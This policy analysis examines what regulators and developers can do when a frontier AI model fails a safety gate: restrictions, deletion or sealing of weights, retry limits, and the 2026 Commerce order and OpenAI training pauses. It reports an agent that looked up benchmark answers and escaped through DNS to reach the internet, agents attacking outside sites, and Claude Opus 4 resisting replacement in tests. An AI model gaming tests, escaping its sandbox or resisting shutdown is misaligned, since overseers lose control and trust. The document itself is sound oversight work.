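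An age limit is not enough for a model that has failed a gate, because waiting nine months does not fix the model. The limit also has less effect during a hold. *From AGI to ASI* puts the total yearly gain in effective compute at a factor of about 11, so a model nine months old would normally be behind the newest by a factor of 11^0.75, or about 6. If a hold leaves only the gain from algorithms, with g at 3, the factor is 3^0.75, or about 2.3. The fallback rule should therefore keep a failed model out of research on its successors until it passes, however old it is. AI Futures Project also wants a named person at each company with the authority to withdraw an internal model, which would be useful if the first signs of trouble appeared between tests.

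### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to take two of the most capable AI models offline for almost three weeks. The case shows what can happen when a government restricts a model that the public already uses. It was not a failed gate, because nobody had set an evaluation or a pass mark beforehand and the order did not limit training compute.

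Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Two days later Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

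Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required the company, "until further notice", to get an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reasons. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

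Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The public lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Anthropic could do this only because it had never released the weights. Its older models stayed available. A US official later told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that when Amodei realised the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the rule about foreigners was a legal means of shutting the models down completely.

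The route was new. Commerce often uses "is-informed" letters to tell companies privately that they need a licence for certain exports. This letter relied on powers over emerging technologies and over goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. But the department had advised since 2009 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

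Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. The US official said that the government's AI testing centre (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) and the National Security Agency found the first changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more. On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organisations on an attached list. The list had around 100 organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, for vetted users, while Fable 5 stayed off. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

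Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick's public statement, in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a review of "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach hostile users. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that his letter to Anthropic also relied on the company's promises to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Under the letter, the department could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

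The two sides disagree about whether there was ever much danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, called the bypass narrow and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted.

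Officials answer that Anthropic did not take the problem seriously. One accused it of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and another told Axios that they had spent hours that Friday asking the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says that in a 1 pm call the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down, but no details of the threat. People close to the company deny that it ever refused to fix anything. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and had not needed a review by other agencies (S&P Global (2026)). Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a further concern, about Chinese access,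 which Anthropic says nobody raised with it in those conversations.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this bypass was nearly harmless, although the company was testing its own case. The comparison doesn't fully answer the government, because Fable 5's filters restrict access to the same underlying model that Mythos 5 uses. Anthropic itself considers Mythos 5's abilities dangerous in the wrong hands, so officials could reasonably worry about what the next bypass would unlock, though they could have said so in the letter.

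### Restrictions without published exit conditions

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, wrote to ask Lutnick which criteria would end the restriction, how long the decision would take and who would make it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* urged Commerce to state the threat and the steps that would remove it. Sources suggested to Axios two ways to end the restriction, neither of which a developer could turn into a work plan. Anthropic could make its models impossible to jailbreak, which may not be achievable, or change its attitude so that officials no longer felt dismissed.

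Without published conditions, Anthropic had to guess what would satisfy the government, and its first guess was wrong. The restriction ended after a new filter, a set of promises and a better working relationship, but outsiders can't tell which of these was decisive. Amazon's report may have been a false alarm, in which case customers lost the models unnecessarily, or it may have revealed a real weakness that a filter against one technique may not fix. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's summary of their view.

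Vague conditions may also discourage developers from speaking openly about danger. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thinks Anthropic invited the order by describing its product as a munition in its press releases. If companies that give frank warnings are targeted first, others will give fewer warnings.

Flexibility has some value. Officials acted within about a day of Amazon's call and restored access in stages as they learned more. But a rule with published conditions can also restore access in stages. In the pathogen example, vetted laboratories could regain access once the model's filters had withstood an agreed number of hours of expert attack, and the public could regain it after a longer open challenge. The rule would also name the body that decides and give it a deadline.

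Restrictions that companies impose on themselves have the same weakness. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved the earlier model partly because of how it reported on its own work. The new model also has a problem with this, since it omits obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra. It may still be far better than the version OpenAI withheld, but none of these reports gives a pass mark, so nobody outside the company can check.

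### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has a statutory version of this power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as keeping it from reaching the market, and recalling it as getting it back or disabling it. The terms presumably mean much the same for models. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding. A provider that ignores a measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

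Anthropic would probably have preferred this procedure, since it had asked for a statutory process based on technical facts. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, and none of the reports on Fable 5 or the Astra models mentions any use of Article 93. Like Lutnick's letter, the article doesn't specify what a provider must show to have a restriction lifted. It also applies to models on the European market, so a developer could probably comply with a recall and still use the model in its own laboratory to build the next one.

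## Deleting the failing model's weights

As long as a restricted model's weights exist, the developer can quietly resume using the model, and others can steal the weights. Deleting the weights prevents both, provided the developer deletes every copy.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), the company's voluntary safety rules, included a deletion rule for models that needed better protection against theft than the company could yet provide. Anthropic would first look for a stopgap, such as moving the weights to an isolated network with no other purpose. If no stopgap reduced the risk enough, it wrote, "we will delete model weights", though it expected to need this rarely. The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, has no such rule.

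### What deletion leaves behind

Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, so a copy fits on one portable drive. A developer usually has several copies, including backups and those on the servers that answer users' requests. It also saves checkpoints, snapshots of the weights during training, so that a hardware fault doesn't ruin the whole run. In the example, a checkpoint from 90% of the way through the 3×10^26 FLOP run would let the developer recreate something close to the failed model in a week instead of seventy days. An order to delete only the final weights would therefore achieve very little.

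Models trained on the failed model's outputs also survive its deletion. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the Chinese company MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own model. Deleting Claude's weights would not have removed the exchanges MiniMax already had. A fallback rule can require a developer to delete any such models it trained itself, but it can't easily reach those trained by foreign competitors. Leaked weights raise the same problem. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that the original developer cannot decommission what others build on them.

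The developer also keeps the training data, the code and its staff's knowledge of what worked. A regulator could hardly order the developer to destroy these, because the developer probably uses most of them for its safe models too.

### How much delay deletion buys

Deleting the weights leaves the training recipe intact, so it delays the developer by the time it takes to train the model again. Retraining on 50,000 H100s takes seventy days and about $60 million of chip time, at the earlier rate of $6 million a week. If algorithmic progress divides the compute needed by g each year, retraining after t years takes 3×10^26 / g^t FLOP.

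If 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues leave unmonitored, can run the failed model, a thief with that cluster could use stolen weights at once. Training the model on the same cluster would instead take about 600 years with today's algorithms. The table shows how both retraining times fall as algorithms improve.

| Yearly gain g | 50,000 H100s, starting in one year | 16 H100s, starting in one year | 16 H100s, starting in three years |
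|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 days | 300 years | 75 years |
| 3 | 23 days | 200 years | 22 years |
| 6 | 12 days | 100 years | 2.8 years |
| 60 | 1 day | 10 years | 1 day |

The developer can undo deletion in weeks, so deletion mainly protects against theft. That protection is strong for a few years unless g is near the top of the range.

How long deletion delays the developer also depends on the ceiling. Under a hold, retraining is legal, so the developer could start the next day and would probably get a model with the same fault. After a step back to 10^26 FLOP, it would have to wait for better algorithms to make up for the lower limit on compute, which takes twelve months if g is 3, and then train for about three weeks. If regulators keep lowering the ceiling to offset better algorithms, the developer can never legally recreate the model. A rule that requires deletion during a hold should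 at least forbid the developer from repeating the training run.

### Confirming that a declared copy is gone

An inspector must first confirm that the file the developer offers to erase is the model that failed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how to do this with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's code and weights. If testers recorded the hash during the evaluation, the inspector can compare it with the hash of the file. A secure chip can sign the result so that the developer cannot forge it, although existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between rival states. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the inspector also needs tamper-proof records of how the developer modified the model.

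The inspector then has to check that the erasure worked. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for cheap internet-connected devices that may contain malware. In its simplest protocol, the inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, then asks for randomly chosen blocks of it. The device cannot store all the random data and also keep its old contents. If it kept old contents in 1% of its memory, it would answer one request correctly about 99% of the time, but its chance of answering 500 requests correctly would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

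A dishonest device could get around this test by having another machine store the random data and supply the answers. Most earlier protocols therefore required the inspector to block all of the device's communication. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) notes that this is hard to enforce against wireless signals. Bursuc and colleagues instead time the answers, so a distant helper would respond too late. In their second protocol, the inspector sends only a short seed, from which the device has to compute the data that fills its memory, rather than transmitting all of that data.

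Data centres are harder to check than small devices. One terabyte of weights is only 0.1% of a petabyte of storage, so the inspector would need about 4,600 requests to reduce the chance of missing it to 1%. That is manageable, but a helper could be in the next rack, too close for timing to reveal it, so the inspector would have to wipe all connected machines together. Flash drives can also retain old data in areas that ordinary commands do not reach. According to *Security of IoT Device* (2022), the most reliable check is to read every physical block, which takes too much time and money to be practical. Watching the developer destroy the drives would probably be simplest, since they cost very little compared with a training run.

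### Copies that nobody declares

An inspector who watches a developer destroy ten drives holding the model's weights still can't tell whether there is an eleventh. Barnett argues that a state may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy of a model, even when it has, and concludes that deletion "would not resolve the problem". Good records would help. If inspectors had logged every copy since the first checkpoint, someone would have had to evade the log to hide one, and employees might report that. But the log has to start before training, when nobody knows whether the model will fail.

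The alternative is to look for anyone running the model. Barnett suggests inspectors could watch for forbidden work, such as the development of biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. Either method would have to cover even small clusters. Scher and colleagues also expect such controls to be more invasive than limits on training, and they conclude that governments need to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. This is a serious objection to both a ladder and deletion, because a gate finds a dangerous model only after it exists. Small steps reduce the chance that the first model to fail is already catastrophically dangerous, but do not eliminate it.

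### The FTC's orders to delete models

The FTC has ordered several companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data. It first did so in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

The Everalbum case of 2021 is the best documented. The company ran a photo app and had used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The law firm Weil reports that Everalbum had to delete any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information, and accept reporting duties for twenty years. It had ninety days to complete the deletion. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, told the FTC that it had complied. Mintz (2024), another law firm, takes this as evidence that the orders destroy algorithms, but that conclusion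 rests on the company's own statement.

In March 2022 the FTC settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children. The companies paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to delete any models developed with data that the FTC said they had improperly collected from children. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) suggests that the FTC may make deletion a standard penalty even where the models are not the real issue. The order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, concerned facial recognition in its shops and extended the duty to delete to third parties, according to *FTC’s Rite Aid Order*. There seems to be no public account, comparable to Paravision's, of what WW, Kurbo or Rite Aid deleted.

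The wording of these orders would suit a failed gate. "In whole or in part" would cover a developer's checkpoints and student models, and extending the order to third parties would cover cloud companies and business customers that hold copies. But the FTC mainly wants to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had. Years of reporting and the threat of penalties may be enough for that, because a company that sells a forbidden model risks discovery. A hidden model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous even if nobody sells it, so a regulator would need much better evidence of deletion than a letter from the developer.

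### Reasons to keep the model

Investigators need the failed model to find out why it failed. Test transcripts and training logs record what it did, but investigators can't use them to see how the model would respond to a new prompt. Checkpoints are particularly useful because testing them in order can show when a fault first appeared. Training the model again may not reproduce the fault, since training involves some randomness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, written after several incidents with the company's own models, stressed the value of understanding how misalignment arises.

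Deletion also makes a false alarm much more damaging. A developer can recover from a few months' delay, but to replace a deleted model it would have to repeat the training run and the post-training. If the ceiling has fallen in the meantime, it may not be allowed to repeat them. The replacement would also behave somewhat differently, so customers who relied on the old model would have to test the new one.

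Some people think the model's own interests count too. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons: some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and, most speculatively, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

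The misbehaviour is the most relevant of these to a gate. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when testers left it no other option, it engaged in what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". If failing a gate meant deletion, a model with this tendency would have a reason to hide its abilities from testers or copy its weights elsewhere. The evidence comes from artificial scenarios, and other models have reacted calmly, such as Claude Sonnet 3.6, which expressed generally neutral sentiments about its retirement when Anthropic interviewed it. Still, it seems unwise to give a model that may be deceptive another reason to deceive.

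Storing an encrypted terabyte costs almost nothing, so even a small chance that a model's interests matter is a reason to preserve it when storage is safe. That reason is much weaker when a theft could lead to mass deaths. Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights would leave room for a fallback rule. In its published account of the character it wants Claude to have, Anthropic makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete. The promise also would not cover a model that failed its gate before any release or significant internal use.

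### Sealed storage, custody and split keys

Sealed storage means encrypting the weights and keeping them offline, so nobody can run the model without unsealing them. The main question is who holds the decryption key.

| Arrangement | Who can run the model again | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage at the developer | The developer | Other parties must trust the developer not to open it |
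| Custody by a third party | The custodian | A custodian with many dangerous models is an attractive target for thieves |
| Split keys | Any group with enough shares of the key | The holders may conspire, or may never agree to open it |
| Deletion | Nobody, without retraining | Investigators lose the model |

Storing the weights with the developer is the quickest option to arrange and may be good enough for the first few days. A third-party custodian has less reason than the developer to use the model, but if the custodian is a government agency, a rival state will hardly regard it as neutral.

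Splitting the key avoids the need to trust any one party. In the standard method, any k of n holders can rebuild the key, but k − 1 of them learn nothing about it. For k = 2, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one other point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. For larger k, a curve replaces the line.

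With five holders and k = 3, the holders can still open the store if two shares are lost, but any three of them can open it even if a government that holds a share objects. If the scheme requires every share, each government has a veto and can also delete the model on its own by destroying its share. This would partly solve the problem of undeclared copies, because a government that has destroyed its share knows that nobody can decrypt any sealed copy, wherever it is, unless someone secretly kept the whole key. But unencrypted copies from before the sealing would still work, and one government could end an investigation that the other wanted to continue.

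Investigators must also decrypt the weights to run the model, and somebody could steal the weights while they are decrypted. The investigators should therefore work in an isolated facility, with inspectors from both states present.

### Smallpox and the postponed deadline

The last known stocks of smallpox virus show how temporary storage can become permanent. The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated in 1980. One laboratory in Atlanta and one in Russia kept live virus. The WHO first planned to dispose of these stocks in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, but the United States and other developed countries wanted them for research. The Assembly set a new date in 1996, then repeatedly postponed destruction so researchers could develop countermeasures (Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get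 Postponed Again?*).

The two countries with the smallpox stocks also led the campaign to keep them, KFF reports. In 2011 they proposed waiting another five years before setting a date for destruction. Iran led the opposition, arguing that the virus could fall into the wrong hands and that scientists could now make vaccines and drugs without it (The Moscow Times, 2011). The World Health Assembly compromised on three years but reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed once "crucial research" was complete, according to CIDRAP's *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (2011). The stocks were still on its agenda in 2024, according to People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*.

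Keeping the smallpox virus may have been the right decision. Many countries used smallpox countermeasures against the recent mpox outbreak, though that does not show that developing them required live virus. CIDRAP (2006) reports fears of undeclared stocks elsewhere, which are also a reason to continue the research. The same argument applies to a failed model, because defenders will want a copy to study if one may have leaked.

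But the Assembly could keep the virus indefinitely just by failing to agree on destroying it, and there was always more research to do. A promise to delete a model "after the investigation" could also be put off indefinitely, especially if the model's developer decides when the investigation is over.

### When deletion should be the default

Deletion makes no sense after an inconclusive or badly run test, because the developer needs the same model to test again. It is also unnecessary when a model's capabilities are too dangerous for its current filters but its weights are safe from theft, since the developer can restrict the model's use to contain the danger while improving the filters.

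The case for immediate deletion is strongest when the model could help a thief cause mass deaths, the developer cannot protect the weights, and nobody can provide sealed storage in time. This is close to Anthropic's old rule. Deletion should then come before the investigation, because nobody can recover stolen weights. Investigators would have to work from the logs, transcripts and training data, or from checkpoints saved before the model had the dangerous ability.

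If the model behaves in ways that nobody can correct, the developer should seal it instead. Inspectors can watch the developer destroy all surplus copies within days, leaving one sealed set of the final weights and the checkpoints investigators want, with a spare in case a drive fails. This removes most opportunities for theft and preserves the evidence. The model can then stay sealed indefinitely if it has no ability that a thief could use to cause mass harm.

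If it has such an ability, the rule should set a deletion date when the model fails, perhaps a year ahead, and allow an extension only if both governments agree. One government could then force deletion by refusing, but by then the investigators would have had a year with the model. The date should not apply while an appeal is pending, because a successful appeal would be of little use to a developer whose model had already been deleted.

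## Conditions for a second attempt

The developer of a failed model will want to attempt the gate again while the model is locked away or restricted. A retry rule must specify what the developer has to learn about the failure, what it has to change, which tests come next, who judges them, how many attempts are allowed and how soon the judge must decide.

Coordinated Pausing, by Alaga and Schuett, covers some of the conditions for a second attempt in the last two of its five steps. In the fourth step, the developer contains the model, for instance by cutting it off from networks, and protects it better against theft. The developer then works out why the model failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls such as staged release. In the fifth step, work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest that this threshold could be higher than the danger threshold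 that triggered the pause, so the model would face harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

They warn that existing training techniques may not be enough to make the model safe, and that interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, is too slow and immature to use during a pause. They don't specify how well a developer must understand a failure before it may continue. That decision could be made by each developer for itself, the developers by vote, an auditor, an industry body or a regulator, and they expect whoever decides to need discretion. The developer would do most of the investigating, probably with third-party oversight.

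### Retesting, repairing or replacing the model

| What the developer submits | When this makes sense | What the developer should have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, unchanged | The test was inconclusive or badly run, or may have been a false alarm | What was wrong with the first test |
| The same model with new safeguards | The filters or security were too weak | That new attacks fail, as well as the old ones |
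| The same model after further training | Post-training could plausibly remove the fault | What caused the fault, and that it has gone |
| A new model | The training method was to blame | What is different about the new method |

If neither the model nor its safeguards have changed, the developer needs a specific objection to the first test to justify a retest. Otherwise, the retest only gives the model another chance to pass by luck.

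A model given further training is the hardest to judge, because training it not to deceive may teach it to deceive more carefully. The rule could require the developer to write down, before the repair, what its diagnosis predicts. Suppose the developer thinks the model lies about its work because training rewarded confident claims of success. If that is right, a repair that stops rewarding such claims should make the model more honest on tasks the gate did not test. If the model improves only on the tested tasks, the diagnosis was probably wrong or the repair superficial.

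Training a new model at 3×10^26 FLOP ties up tens of thousands of chips for months, so few developers will submit one new model after another in the hope of passing by luck. But with a post-training allowance of 3×10^25 FLOP, a developer could make thirty variants of an old model at 10^24 FLOP each and submit whichever looked best. A limit on attempts should therefore count all variants of one base model together.

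### How much a pass proves after a failure

Suppose 20% of the models that reach a gate are unsafe, and the tests give the wrong answer for 10% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. A model that passes the first time then has a 2.7% chance of being unsafe, while one that fails has a 69% chance. If the failed model passes a second test that is equally accurate and independent of the first, the two results cancel out and the chance that it is unsafe returns to 20%. It needs one more such pass to get down to 2.7%. This is a good reason for Alaga and Schuett's higher safety threshold.

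A repair makes a later pass stronger evidence of safety, especially when the developer understands what went wrong. If the repair has a 50% chance of removing the fault, a model that then passes has a 5.6% chance of being unsafe. If the developer is guessing at the cause and the repair has only a 10% chance of working, the chance that the model is unsafe after a pass is 15.5%.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

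If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least one of n attempts is 1 − 0.9^n. To keep that overall chance at 10%, its chance of passing each attempt must be no more than 1 − 0.9^(1/n).

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one false pass, at 10% per attempt | Chance per attempt that keeps the total at 10% |
|---|---|---|
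| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% |

Stricter tests also fail more safe models. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe models follow bell curves of equal width, and the original pass mark lets through 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. If the mark were raised until only 2.1% of unsafe models passed, only about 70% of safe models would pass. A second attempt would raise that to 91%, so most safe models that failed the first time would be delayed rather than blocked.

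The pass mark could also rise with each attempt. If the chance of a false pass halves each time, from 5% at the first attempt to 2.5% at the second and so on, the chance of at least one false pass stays below 10% however many attempts there are. This holds even if the attempts are not independent, because that chance cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances.

Nobody can measure error rates this small. To be 95% confident that a test passes fewer than 2.1% of unsafe models, evaluators would have to try it on about 140 models known to be unsafe and see every one fail. Far fewer frontier models than that have confirmed faults. A low fixed limit on attempts is easier to defend, perhaps two or three before the developer must start again with a new model. Attempts that the evaluators spoiled shouldn't count towards the limit.

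### Why attempts are not independent

Successive attempts share testers, methods and much of the model, which can make the 41% figure too high or too low. Suppose the tests always miss one unsafe model in ten, because they don't measure its fault, and always catch the other nine. Five attempts then let through the same 10% of unsafe models as one attempt, and repeating the tests doesn't help find them.

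More often, the developer probably learns from each failure. If the chance of a false pass rises from 10% on the first attempt to 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on the next four, an unsafe model has an 85% chance of passing at least once. This can happen without any intent to cheat. The developer reads the evaluators' report, trains away the behaviours it describes and keeps the version with the best results. These steps improve the score whether or not they fix the underlying fault.

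A pass on the second attempt can be much weaker evidence of safety if developers have trained on the tests. Suppose half of the resubmitted models have really been repaired and half have only learned to pass. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second pass fresh tests, one in ten of the models that pass is unsafe. If developers have trained on the tests and the second group's pass rate rises to 60%, four in ten of the models that pass are unsafe.

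Unseen tests solve part of this problem by catching memorised answers and narrow repairs, such as a filter that blocks one known attack but not its variations. But they can't expose a danger that nobody has thought to test for. They also don't help much with a model that recognises tests in general and behaves well whenever it suspects one, because it doesn't need to have seen the questions before.

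Fresh tests also run out. Good biology tests need scarce experts, and the developer learns something about the next attempt from every report on a failed one. But the developer needs details to diagnose a failure. A reasonable compromise is to give the developer everything about the tests its model failed, retire those tests and use a reserved set for the retry. Testing can also be risky. Alaga and Schuett compare evaluations that try to bring out dangerous behaviour to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it.

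### How the FDA restarts a drug trial

American drug regulators have had a retry rule for decades. Under Section 312.42 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can place a clinical hold on a drug trial, which delays its start or suspends it if it is under way. The FDA may do this if the trial puts participants at unreasonable risk, or if the sponsor, usually a drug company, has supplied too little information to assess the risk. The second ground is similar to a model failing a compute escalation gate for lack of evidence.

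During a hold on an ongoing trial, the sponsor may not put new participants on the drug. It should also take existing participants off it, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The FDA must explain the hold in writing within thirty days of imposing it. To have the hold lifted, the sponsor makes a written request and submits a "complete response" to the issues the FDA identified. The FDA then has thirty calendar days to tell the sponsor whether it is lifting the hold, and why. Even if the FDA misses that deadline, the sponsor may not proceed until the FDA notifies it that the hold has been lifted.

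By contrast, a new trial can normally begin thirty days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. A trial that the FDA has stopped can never restart just because the agency hasn't responded. The stricter rule for stopped trials makes sense because somebody has already found a specific reason for concern.

A compute gate could use most of this procedure. The written explanation gives the developer a specific list of faults to answer, and requiring a complete response would stop the developer from answering a finding of deception with evidence about its filters. The deadline protects the developer from a regulator that never replies. But thirty days may be too short if the judge has to run new tests as well as read documents, so the rule should set separate deadlines for testing and deciding. The judge could also gain time by calling a response incomplete. To limit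 this, the rule could give the judge only a few days to raise that objection.

Section 312.42 doesn't limit how many times a sponsor may respond to a hold, although the FDA may make an application inactive if all its trials have been on hold for a year or more. A limit on attempts is more necessary for a gate than for a drug trial, because a developer can train a model on what the gate tests for, while a drug can't be trained to pass the FDA's review.

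### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI stopped and restarted some of its frontier training twice between July and October 2026. Both times, the company decided for itself that it was ready to continue, though neither stop was a failed gate.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives two triggers for the first stop. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level of the company's cybersecurity scale.

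Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored restricted code execution, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold when the post appeared. Smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

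During this time OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within thirty minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI also required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but the post gives no measure of how strong.

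OpenAI decided when to resume, and the post mentions no outside party with a say in that decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities, at the same time. OpenAI was therefore changing its standards while judging whether it had met them.

### The September pause and the October restart

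The second stop followed an incident in a training run. OpenAI's report on it, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), describes an agent that had to identify a person from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a benchmark for finding obscure information. It downloaded the benchmark's questions and scoring script from the stored copy and searched them for the answer. It then discovered that DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, could still reach the outside world, and used it to question a public chatbot. Known tests therefore have another weakness, because a capable agent may look up the answers on its own.

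OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but it was the first since the company had strengthened its security after the Hugging Face attack. In August, OpenAI had described new controls meant to prevent a single compromised service from giving a model internet access, but it had only started to put them in place that month. A month later, a single gap in the DNS filtering gave a model internet access. The monitors raised an alert, and the run was expected to stop automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

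The company abandoned that training run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume the paused work only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and carried out further red-teaming (simulated attacks on its own systems). It also decided never to resume training the model involved, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". That seems the right choice when a model still does something that training has punished, because there is no obvious reason why more of the same training would work.

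NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's incident report gives 20 September. OpenAI's later post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, also points to 20 September. As quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it puts the restart on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's date is probably a typo for the 20th.

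The full pause was probably shorter than 11 days. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause afterwards. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates that decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving federal websites. If that date is right, the rest of the work stopped for about six days, and the company's 11-day count starts from the incident.

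During the pause, OpenAI blocked the DNS route in two independent ways and had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and now trains its frontier models without any internet access. It will keep that limit until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe those safeguards. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened.

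### Was the exit condition circular?

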